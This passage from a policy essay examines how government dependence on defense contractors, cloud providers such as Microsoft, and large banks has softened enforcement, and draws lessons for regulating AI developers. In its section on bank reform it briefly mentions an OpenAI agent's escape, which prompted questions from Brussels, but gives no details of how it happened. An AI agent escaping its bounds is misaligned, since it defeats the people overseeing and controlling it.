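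AI models are also much quicker to replace than launch sites or aircraft. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from all its classified work, whereas a replacement for one of Boeing's launch sites was not ready after more than a year. New aircraft can take decades to develop. An AI company that escapes a penalty because its model has no substitute may lose that protection when a competitor releases a better model, whereas the number of weapons suppliers has stayed low for a generation.

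Even this kind of dependence can change, though slowly, as it did in launch services. The Air Force had worked to keep both Boeing and Lockheed in the market, but the two companies combined their government launch businesses in 2006, leaving one main supplier. SpaceX later gave the government a second option, and the government came to rely heavily on it. By 2025 SpaceX was flying 11 of the 12 larger missions in the military's main launch program, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

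Waivers would also be less useful for AI. They can soften a penalty against one company, as they did for Boeing, but they would not help the military if a safety rule delayed every company's next model.

SpaceX owns xAI, so it is both a defense contractor and an AI company. About a fifth of the combined company's 2025 revenue came from the US government. The Pentagon could replace Grok with ChatGPT or Gemini fairly easily, but it has no comparable replacement for SpaceX's rockets. Emerson's theory predicts that a company can use dependence in one area to win concessions in another, so a regulator planning to penalize xAI over Grok might have to worry about satellite launches. SpaceX has not publicly threatened to withhold launches over AI regulation, but Musk briefly threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft during a quarrel partly about a spending bill.

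## Cloud providers and government security oversight

A government that uses cloud computing rents storage, processing power and software in a company's data centers. Its security reviewers can in theory reject any cloud product, but agencies may start using one before the review is finished, and a rejection would then disrupt their work. Microsoft's dealings with the US government are the best-documented example, largely because the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica has investigated them for years. Its articles draw on internal documents but also on unnamed former employees and officials, and Microsoft disputes much of the reporting.

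### The 2023 breach

In May and June 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the attack worked. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token, signed with a secret key, that proves who they are. The hackers had somehow obtained a key from 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but did not. After a large outage that year, it also stopped replacing such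 keys by hand, although it had no automatic system to replace them.

The board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate." Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, then left it uncorrected for months after realizing that part of it had no evidence behind it. The board suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until its security had improved substantially.

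The board could only make recommendations, and no federal fine or canceled contract appears to have followed. Microsoft did promise to put security "above all else." Robert Joyce, a member of the board, credited the company with significant effort to fix old weaknesses (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). His praise carries some weight because he had just signed a harsh report, but he wrote too early to know whether the changes would work. Microsoft has more than a billion customers to reassure, which gives it a reason to respond to public criticism even without a government penalty.

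### Free upgrades that became permanent

The State Department caught the hackers because it paid for Microsoft's most expensive government license, the G5, which included a log of who had opened which mailbox. Customers on cheaper licenses could not see this log. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

The Biden administration had asked Microsoft for something similar in 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in one of its products during the SolarWinds attack on federal agencies. According to ProPublica, officials wanted the government's existing licenses to include the advanced security tools. Microsoft would not include them permanently, but it offered them free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

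Former salespeople told ProPublica that the aim was to turn agencies into paying customers. The G5 cost nearly 60% more than the license most agencies had, and many had refused it for years because they already bought similar tools elsewhere. Microsoft had offered a free trial of one tool earlier in 2021, but few agencies used it. This time the consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the software and trained the staff. Salespeople also encouraged agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products. Every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after renewals in 2022 and 2023.

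Microsoft says its prices were transparent from the start, so unlike in a classic hold-up, agencies could see what they would owe after the free year. But by the time that year ended, they had less choice because they had built their security around Microsoft's tools and, in some cases, had removed the alternatives.

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, said the company's only goal was to meet an urgent government request and that agencies were free to buy from others. The Defense Department said it had tested several companies' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security. The 2023 breach gives the department's security claim some support, since the State Department discovered the hackers through its G5 license. The upgrade probably made agencies safer from attack but also more reliant on Microsoft, whose flaws had helped the attackers.

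Some lawyers doubted that the deals were legal. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought they might break the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no earlier case that had applied it this way. He considered debarment highly unlikely for a supplier of Microsoft's size. Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an antitrust investigation that covered the free offers. Microsoft denies any wrongdoing.

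### FedRAMP and GCC High

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, has checked the security of cloud products since 2011. One FedRAMP review is supposed to spare every agency from doing its own. But an agency can also vet a product itself and start using it while FedRAMP finishes its review.

In early 2020, the Justice Department approved Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for highly sensitive data, and soon deployed it. FedRAMP began its own review that April.

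ProPublica reconstructed the next five years from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft called the request too challenging, so the reviewers offered to start with diagrams for email alone, but they never received the detail they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review, which meant Microsoft would have to start again. The White House had called Conrad after the Storm-0558 breach, and he understood that it would support him if he stood firm.

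FedRAMP could therefore refuse Microsoft, at least for a while. The strongest resistance came from its own customers. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticized FedRAMP's work. Pentagon officials also called to ask about the delay. Their contractors could use only cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, and some already using GCC High worried they were breaking the rules.

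Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High, and it reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, but it attached conditions and warned agencies about unknown risks.

The team gave agencies' existing use of GCC-H as one reason to approve it, warning in its written summary, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." It concluded that approval with continued oversight was the better value. In a later article, ProPublica gave FedRAMP's lack of resources as another reason for the approval.

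FedRAMP's approval of GCC High has a reasonable defense. Agencies make the final decision about which risks to accept, so some might have kept using the product even if FedRAMP had refused. FedRAMP would then have lost its chance to set conditions, and no one's data would have been safer. But that defense also depends on the product already being in use. In 2020 a refusal would have affected mainly the Justice Department, whereas by 2024 it would have affected several agencies and part of the defense industry. The security concerns remained, but the government's own loss from enforcing a rule (C in the earlier formula) had grown during the review, without Microsoft having to threaten to withdraw anything.

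Microsoft rejects this account. Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for the product, calls the reporting flawed in a post titled *Built on Trust*. Lorimer says that the authorization followed an exhaustive technical review and that plans to fix remaining problems are standard practice. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams. But when ProPublica read him the team's findings, he called them "pretty damning" and said he was surprised. Microsoft says it never received the findings.

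The Justice Department declined to comment. Rogers, who now works for Microsoft, stands by her approval of GCC High, and the company says her hiring was unrelated to it. GSA did not answer questions about the product but defended the program, saying that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough." On that view, no one at FedRAMP is responsible for refusing an unsafe product, and many agencies lack the staff to do it.

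### Engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Department rules barred foreigners from accessing the data, which was sensitive but not classified. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances, to enter the engineers' commands for them. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour. One escort said they trusted the engineers' commands but "really can't tell" whether any were malicious.

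Nobody has shown that an engineer used this access to attack the government. Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' systems or data, and that the escorts received training. It also said it had told the government about the arrangement. But ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers.

Dependence does not explain how the arrangement began, because the Pentagon was then only a prospective cloud customer of Microsoft and could more easily have walked away. Officials suggested during the early talks that Microsoft hire US citizens to do the work, but the Microsoft manager who handled the talks said this would have cost too much. Ignorance may better explain why the practice lasted, since even the Pentagon's former chief information officer said he had not known about it.

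Officials acted quickly once the practice became public. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems within days. In August, Hegseth announced an outside audit, an investigation and a "letter of concern" that accused the company of a breach of trust. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) describes the letter as milder than a "cure notice," which can lead to the end of a contract. The Pentagon banned the practice for all its technology suppliers in September, and Congress wrote a similar ban into law in December. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month what the investigations had found.

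The government made a new rule but had announced no penalty for past conduct. Although the Pentagon depends on Microsoft, the rule was relatively easy to impose because the Pentagon kept all of its Microsoft services. Canceling a contract would have hurt both the Pentagon and Microsoft.

### How far a second cloud supplier helps

The Pentagon has tried to avoid relying on one cloud company. In 2021 it canceled a contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone, and in 2022 it divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It can now choose among four suppliers for new projects, which should help it negotiate prices and makes it easier to give future work to a different supplier.

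But those contracts mainly cover computing power and storage. They do little to replace the email, documents and login systems that staff use every day, and moving a system from one cloud to another can still be slow. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained that the Pentagon was increasing its dependence on Microsoft by buying the G5 upgrade, even though it already had four cloud suppliers.

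FedRAMP has also become more willing to threaten companies with removal. In a 2026 test of whether companies answered its security messages, it gave those that didn't respond until August 4 to submit a plan or lose their certification the next day (FedRAMP, 2026). That July, Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government at all, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). These are real threats, but much of the government probably doesn't rely on a company that ignores its regulator's messages, so removing a product as widely used as GCC High would be a far better test of FedRAMP's willingness to remove companies.

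### Britain's two main suppliers

The British Cabinet Office's digital unit warned in a paper, which The Register obtained in 2024, that lock-in was inhibiting the government's "negotiating power over the cloud vendors." If nothing changed, the public sector might within a decade be unable to negotiate favorable terms, according to Data Center Dynamics. The unit singled out Amazon and Microsoft, IT Brew (2024) reported.

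Officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate this in an internal document, though a unit that wanted a new purchasing strategy had some reason to stress the danger of the old one. The officials warned about prices and products, and did not say that ministers had avoided regulating either company.

Poor management accounts for some of the weakness. The National Audit Office (2025), Britain's public spending watchdog, found that 15 people managed the government's relationships with its largest digital suppliers. The central buying agency appeared to lose track of when one of its Microsoft agreements would expire, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers*. More staff could fix these problems without reducing the government's use of these suppliers.

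Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar view of the market. In July 2025, its inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft together received up to 70% of British customers' cloud spending and that technical and commercial barriers made switching hard, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. Amazon and Microsoft both criticized the findings.

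The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status," which would let it impose binding rules on their prices, licenses and compatibility with competitors. In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from the companies on compatibility and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, according to Tech Policy Press. It also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software but not into either company's cloud services. The law firm Macfarlanes called this a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

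Fear of losing service probably doesn't explain this restraint. Binding rules on egress fees would have made it easier for the government to leave its cloud providers, so its dependence gave it good reason to want them. Lobbying may have mattered more, since smaller cloud companies complained that the largest ones had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. The CMA may also have thought that voluntary commitments would work faster.

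The CMA was firmer with Microsoft's business software. In October 2026 it proposed giving this part of the company strategic market status (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Much of the British government runs on that software too, so widespread use did not stop the regulator from proposing tighter control. But the status would not take software away from users, whereas a refusal by FedRAMP might have.

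### Cloud companies as hosts for AI

The companies that run government clouds also host many of the AI models that agencies use. Claude first became available on the Pentagon's classified networks partly through Amazon, and Google both develops frontier models and rents out the computers that run them. An agency may be able to switch models within the same cloud, as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests, but switching clouds would mean moving the agency's data and rebuilding the software around it.

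The government may therefore depend on a cloud host for longer than it depends on any particular model. This matters for security because a rule requiring strong protection against the theft of model weights would apply partly to the cloud company that stores them. If that company broke the rule, a regulator might find the company harder to suspend than a developer whose model had several substitutes.

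Civilian agencies blocked Claude within about a week, which suggests that a near-free chatbot is easier to drop than Microsoft's security tools were. An AI assistant built into an agency's email and document software could be harder to drop, because the agency might have to change its whole office system. The CMA is examining how Microsoft bundles its software and whether rivals can compete with its AI assistant, Copilot, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*.

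FedRAMP is now approving AI products faster and with few staff. ProPublica reported that the program had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete FedRAMP's full accelerated process for moderately sensitive data. Faster decisions could keep agencies from coming to rely on a product while its review drags on, as happened with GCC High, but they could also leave reviewers less time to find serious problems. FedRAMP examines whether a service protects government data, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

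For AI, the timing of a safety review matters more than the speed of the review. The White House's August framework puts the review before release, when few agencies can already depend on the model. If officials found a serious flaw a year after release, they would be in the same position as FedRAMP in 2024, when agencies were already using the product they were asking it to approve.

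## Banks that states both need and regulate

Governments depended on banks long before they depended on cloud providers or AI companies. Banks buy government bonds, which lets a government spend more than it collects in taxes. They also move wages and pensions between accounts and lend to households and businesses. People call a bank "too big to fail" when they expect the government to rescue it because its collapse would do too much damage.

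*Origins of too big to fail policy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, traces too-big-to-fail rescues to an older "essentiality doctrine", which let US regulators help a bank they considered essential to its community. Regulators used the doctrine at least twice for banks that were not too big to fail, and they had been stretching it for years by the time they rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984.

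### How the need for banks shapes the rules

The economist Charles Calomiris and the political scientist Stephen Haber argue in their book *Fragile by Design* (2014) that banking rules are "the product of political deals", a phrase quoted in the Cato Institute's *Fatalistically Flawed*. Calomiris told a Hoover Institution seminar that governments cannot fully escape conflicts of interest. They borrow from the banks they regulate, enforce debts against people whose votes they need, and decide how much depositors lose when a bank fails.

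During the American Civil War, Congress created national banks to help pay for the war. Law & Liberty explains that these banks could profit by issuing paper money, but their licenses required them to buy an equivalent amount of federal bonds.

Another of Calomiris and Haber's examples has less to do with what the state needed. From about 1810 to 1994, the United States limited banks' ability to open branches and merge. Small local banks wanted protection from bigger competitors, and farmers supported them, according to Columbia Business School. The limits this coalition secured made the banking system less stable. Calomiris and Haber therefore give good reasons to expect politics to influence bank regulation, but a state's dependence on banks is only one source of that influence.

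### Delays in closing failing banks

An insolvent bank can stay open for years by using new deposits to pay back old ones, so someone has to decide when to close it. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) tested whether governments delay acting on a failing bank when other banks are also weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions bought 32.

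Their statistical model estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which governments take over banks that have survived so far. In simplified form it is:

λ(t) = b(t) × exp(βX)

Here b(t) is the baseline rate at time t, X is a set of characteristics of the bank and its country, and β measures how much each characteristic affects the rate. Brown and Dinç estimated a separate hazard for purchases by other banks, because a bank that a rival has bought can no longer fail on its own. If officials considered only the bank they were deciding about, the health of other banks should not have affected their decision.

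A bank's hazard of takeover was about 15% to 40% higher when the country's other banks were fairly healthy (75th percentile) than when they were fairly weak (25th). For example, a yearly risk of 5% when the other banks were weak would be roughly 6% to 7% when they were healthy. The effect was stronger for larger banks and in countries with larger budget deficits, which suggests that governments were putting off the cost of the cleanup.

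*Too many to fail*, a Bank of England working paper, offers another explanation. Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but if many fail together, the survivors can't afford them all, and the regulator may find a bailout cheaper than liquidation.

Officials also delay for reasons unrelated to the state's needs. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) note that supervisors may want to hide their own past mistakes, and Brown and Dinç found fewer takeovers before elections. Brown and Dinç's data also leave out less visible measures, such as emergency loans, so some governments that seemed to do nothing may have used such measures.

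The finding matters for AI because it concerns a whole industry. The Pentagon could move its work away from one supplier that broke a testing law, but if all its frontier suppliers broke it, a regulator would have a reason to delay enforcement.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American arm. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for five years and charged none of the bank's employees.

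The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. The committee's Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the committee itself had not adopted it, so the emails deserve more weight than the commentary. They give this sequence for the autumn of 2012:

- On September 4, the head of the Justice Department's money laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering seeking a guilty plea.
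- On September 10, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial trouble, especially in Europe and Asia.
- On September 11, the US regulator of national banks said that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. British regulators said that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster", according to a Treasury lawyer's notes of the call.
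- On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC's executives, and the department offered to defer prosecution.

The staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled their own specialists because they feared for the financial system. That is the most natural reading of the emails, but the Justice Department never gave the committee its own records, so the leaders' reasons can only be inferred. They may have been guessing about the danger, since a Treasury official later testified that the Treasury had told prosecutors it could not offer "any meaningful assessment" of what a criminal case would do.

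Holder seemed to confirm the problem in March 2013, when he told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". In American Banker's *Transcript*, he also says twice that he is not talking about HSBC, but the House staff's long quotation from the testimony omits both disclaimers. He retreated that May, telling another committee that "Banks are not too big to jail" (Breslow 2013, *Eric Holder backtracks remarks on too big to jail*).

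Holder's first statement is still some of the best evidence of forbearance in any industry. Officials rarely admit that a company's importance has held them back, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying so.

The severity of the possible penalty also protected HSBC. A guilty plea would have put its charter at risk, and losing the charter might have ruined the bank. As with the debarment of defense contractors, officials hesitated to use a punishment that could also hurt everyone who relied on the company.

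### What the prosecution data show

Brandon Garrett, a law professor who collects records of corporate prosecutions, found only four bank convictions from 2001 to 2012. In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016), he also counted 66 agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let financial institutions avoid conviction. Prosecutors charged employees in only 23 of those cases, and most of those charged were junior.

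Prosecutors then became bolder. In 2014 they won convictions against Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas, which paid almost $9 billion. Neither conviction caused the kind of panic British officials had predicted for HSBC, so prosecutors may have been too cautious in 2012. Eighty banks settled criminal cases in 2015, although most did so under a one-time program for Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade taxes.

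Enforcement did not stay this bold. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett 2020) reports that total corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion in the last 20 months of the Obama administration to $3.4 billion in the first 20 months of Trump's first term. A few huge cases can distort such totals, which also cover companies other than banks. But US dependence on banks did not suddenly increase in 2017, so a change in policy explains the drop better than dependence does.

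In *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams doubts that such data can show leniency, because nobody knows how much corporate crime there is and prosecutors may have given up convictions in return for larger payments or deeper reforms. His objection applies more to Garrett's totals than to the HSBC case, where emails show officials discussing the bank's importance while choosing between a guilty plea and a milder settlement.

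### Governments that lean on banks

A state that needs banks may also put pressure on them. In *The Invisible Hand of the Government*, Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019) studied such pressure during the European debt crisis, when investors were reluctant to lend to Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. They compared 46 domestic banks with 14 foreign-owned ones in those countries.

The study relies on the uneven timing of government borrowing. Italy, for example, had to replace €62.7 billion of maturing debt in September 2011 but only €15.7 billion the next month. Earlier governments had set those dates years before, so they did not depend on how attractive the bonds were then. If governments were pressing their own banks to buy, domestic banks should have bought more than foreign ones mainly in the months when a lot of debt came due.

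Ongena and colleagues found that in the months when governments' need was high, domestic banks increased their holdings of their government's bonds by 7.1 percentage points more than foreign banks did. The difference was larger for banks that had received government support and for banks with little capital. State ownership made no difference, so the banks that yielded to government pressure seem to have been those that owed the government a favor or expected to need one.

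Nobody recorded the conversations, and domestic banks had their own reason to help, since a failed bond sale would have raised their borrowing costs too. Still, the timing is hard to explain without some pressure or understanding between governments and banks.

These governments used their influence to get weak banks to lend more to governments that investors already distrusted, rather than to make banks safer. This tied the fortunes of the banks and the governments more closely together. The Pentagon similarly used its power over suppliers to get something it needed when it demanded that AI companies drop their usage limits.

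### Stricter rules for the most important banks

The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis is the best counterexample to the idea that states go easy on companies they need. The world's largest economies identified the banks whose failure would do the most damage and agreed to regulate them more strictly than other banks. The main measures were:

- Capital surcharges. A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before lenders or depositors lose anything. The most important global banks must hold extra capital worth at least 1% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge therefore needs $20 billion more than an otherwise identical bank without one.
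- Stress tests. Regulators imagine a severe recession and calculate how much capital each bank would have left. In 2009 US authorities told banks that fell short to raise more, and threatened to take partial ownership if they didn't. Some analysts thought that Europe's 2010 test was so gentle that it amounted to forbearance.
- Resolution plans. These set out how officials would close or restructure a failing bank while its essential services kept running. In a "bail-in", they cancel some of the bank's debts or turn them into shares, so that its investors pay for the failure and taxpayers don't.

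The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, examined the results in a draft report, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020). The report found that the most important banks had raised their capital ratios more than other banks had, and that their profits had fallen relative to other banks'. Credit rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming that the government would rescue these banks.

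But these banks could still borrow more cheaply than others, partly because lenders expected a rescue. Their advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was at least as large as before the crisis. In its final report, the Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had benefited society overall. It admitted that its evidence was indirect, because few banks had gone through resolution. Its members had also helped design the reforms they were judging. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) considered the board's view of capital too narrow and wrote, "Too-big-to-fail is still with us."

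### The Credit Suisse rescue

The first large test came in March 2023, when customers and investors lost confidence in Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. Swiss officials had been preparing for this with American and British officials since the previous summer. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a full bail-in would have let the bank reopen with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what the rules required.

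Swiss officials doubted that the plan would restore confidence, so they instead arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse, with public loans and a government guarantee against some of the losses. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) pointed out that this went against a central aim of the reforms, that taxpayers should not have to rescue banks. Agustín Carstens, who then led the Bank for International Settlements, said that the plan would have put losses on more of the bank's creditors and needed less public support, according to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*.

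The Financial Stability Board took some comfort from the episode, because the plan had given the Swiss a workable alternative to a rescue. The Swiss regulator said it would have carried out the bail-in on March 19 if the banks had not agreed to merge that day. But investors had reason to trust resolution plans less afterwards, because officials had spent years preparing one for this kind of bank and then chose a rescue.

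The bank's official numbers had also shown little sign of trouble. On March 15, Swiss authorities confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the regulator considered it no longer viable.

### Why the same need can delay penalties and justify rules

An example with invented numbers shows how a government can be both lenient and strict with the same bank. Suppose an ordinary bank's failure would cost the country 100 and an essential bank's failure would cost 1,000. A safety rule costs 5 a year and cuts each bank's yearly chance of failure from 2% to 1%. A harsh penalty for a past crime is worth 50 as a deterrent but has a 10% chance of destroying the bank.

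| | Ordinary bank | Essential bank |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit of the safety rule | 1 | 10 |
| Is the rule worth its cost of 5? | No | Yes |
| Expected damage from the penalty | 10 | 100 |
| Is the penalty worth imposing? | Yes | No |

When a country needs a bank, preventing trouble there is more valuable, but punishing the bank afterwards is more dangerous. The government should therefore impose the preventive rule only on essential banks and the penalty only on ordinary ones. This fits the record fairly well, since regulators raised capital requirements for large banks after 2008, while prosecutors worried about what a conviction would do to HSBC.

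The same reasoning supports some AI rules better than others. Capital requirements help keep a bank running, which is what the state needs from it. Rules that protect a model against theft or sabotage would likewise make it more dependable for the government, but rules that delay the next model would not.

### Whether AI has what bank reform had

Governments tightened bank rules after a crisis that had cost them enormous sums, and no AI failure has done comparable damage. Fear of what Mythos could do led to an 18-day order and voluntary reviews in the United States, and the escape of an OpenAI agent led to formal questions from Brussels. Politicians might do much more after a disaster, but safety rules made then would come too late to prevent it.

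Bank reform also relied on regulators that already had legal powers and staff who knew the banks. The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers but few staff. The United States has skilled testers, but no regulator there can require a developer to hold back a model simply because it failed a safety test.

Measurement is a harder problem. A capital ratio lets a regulator apply one standard to every bank, though Credit Suisse showed how much the ratio can miss. Testers can count the steps an AI model completes in a simulated cyberattack, but they have no accepted way to turn that count into a probability of serious harm. This makes it difficult to say how much extra protection a more capable model should need.

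Resolution planning would be easier to copy. Agencies could keep a tested substitute for each important model and rehearse the switch every year. Contracts could let them continue using a working copy if the supplier lost its license or left. With practice, agencies should be able to switch faster than the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude, so the government could more easily punish one company.

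### Rules for the technology suppliers of banks

Financial regulators now also supervise some of the technology companies that banks rely on. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes dependence a reason to supervise a company more closely. It lets regulators designate a supplier as critical based on how much harm its failure would do, how many financial firms use it and how easily those firms could replace it.

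The regulators can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that obstructs them up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue per day for up to six months. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 million a day, or roughly $250 million over six months. They can't fine a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using its service.

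The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models.

Britain gave its financial regulators similar powers in a 2023 law, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The regulators can give a critical supplier orders or stop it from serving financial firms, but only after the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

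Both regimes could cover Anthropic or OpenAI if enough banks came to rely on them directly. For now, the European regime mainly reaches AI developers through the cloud companies that host their models. Even a designated developer would only have to show that its service to banks was secure and dependable. Financial regulators could not use these powers to stop it from releasing a model that helped criminals attack hospitals. They might also hesitate to order banks to leave a major cloud provider, their harshest penalty, because that could interrupt the payments the law is meant to protect.

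## Keeping the regulator separate from the customer

A government might rely heavily on AI companies and still regulate them well if the officials who make the rules don't share the buyers' interests. On this middle view, dependence weakens regulation only when the customer can influence the regulator. The earlier bargaining model can express the idea with one more term:

B > w × (C + p × L × T)

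Here w is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the government's losses as a customer. It is 1 for an official who buys AI and 0 for a regulator who ignores these losses completely. In an earlier example, an official dropped a rule because losses of 110 outweighed a benefit of 100. A regulator with a w below about 0.91 would impose the same rule.

The ideal w is above zero, because the losses can be real. An army that has to wait for a better model may be less able to defend the country. Separation makes sense if buyers give their own losses too much weight compared with the harm a model could do to everyone else. The United States has tried separation in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation.

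### Nuclear power after 1974

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, while also making the government's nuclear weapons. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most of its other work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The people who licensed reactors no longer worked for an agency that was trying to get more reactors built.

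Many of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and they kept its habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

The split also left most of the government's weapons plants outside the NRC's authority. The Department of Energy oversaw its own plants, and by the late 1980s serious safety and contamination problems had emerged at several of them. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the plants but let it make only recommendations. An AI regulator that covered public releases but not military use would leave a similar gap.

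Some critics think the NRC became too cautious. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. A separate AI commission could face the same order from a president who also commands the largest military customer of the companies the commission regulates.

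### Offshore oil after 2010

The Minerals Management Service leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs, so the government had a financial interest in the drilling it was supposed to make safe. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that royalty staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with company employees.

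The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. After the split, inspectors no longer answered to managers whose job was to raise money.

However, all three offices still answered to the same secretary. A presidential commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, led by a director with a fixed term. The new safety bureau also had to compete with oil companies for engineers, and it kept writing the industry's own technical standards into its rules. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, it loosened parts of the well-control rule it had adopted after the spill.

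### Aviation after 1996

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. Lawmakers wrote in their report on the bill that they wanted to address any public perception of a conflict and did not intend to change the agency's organization or functions.

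Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation more than 20 years before the 737 MAX crashes, but the agency kept relying on manufacturers' staff for much of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing managed a unit of its own employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The agency's legal mission mattered less than its need for Boeing's knowledge. In 2020, after the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who do this work.

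### Where the American testers sit

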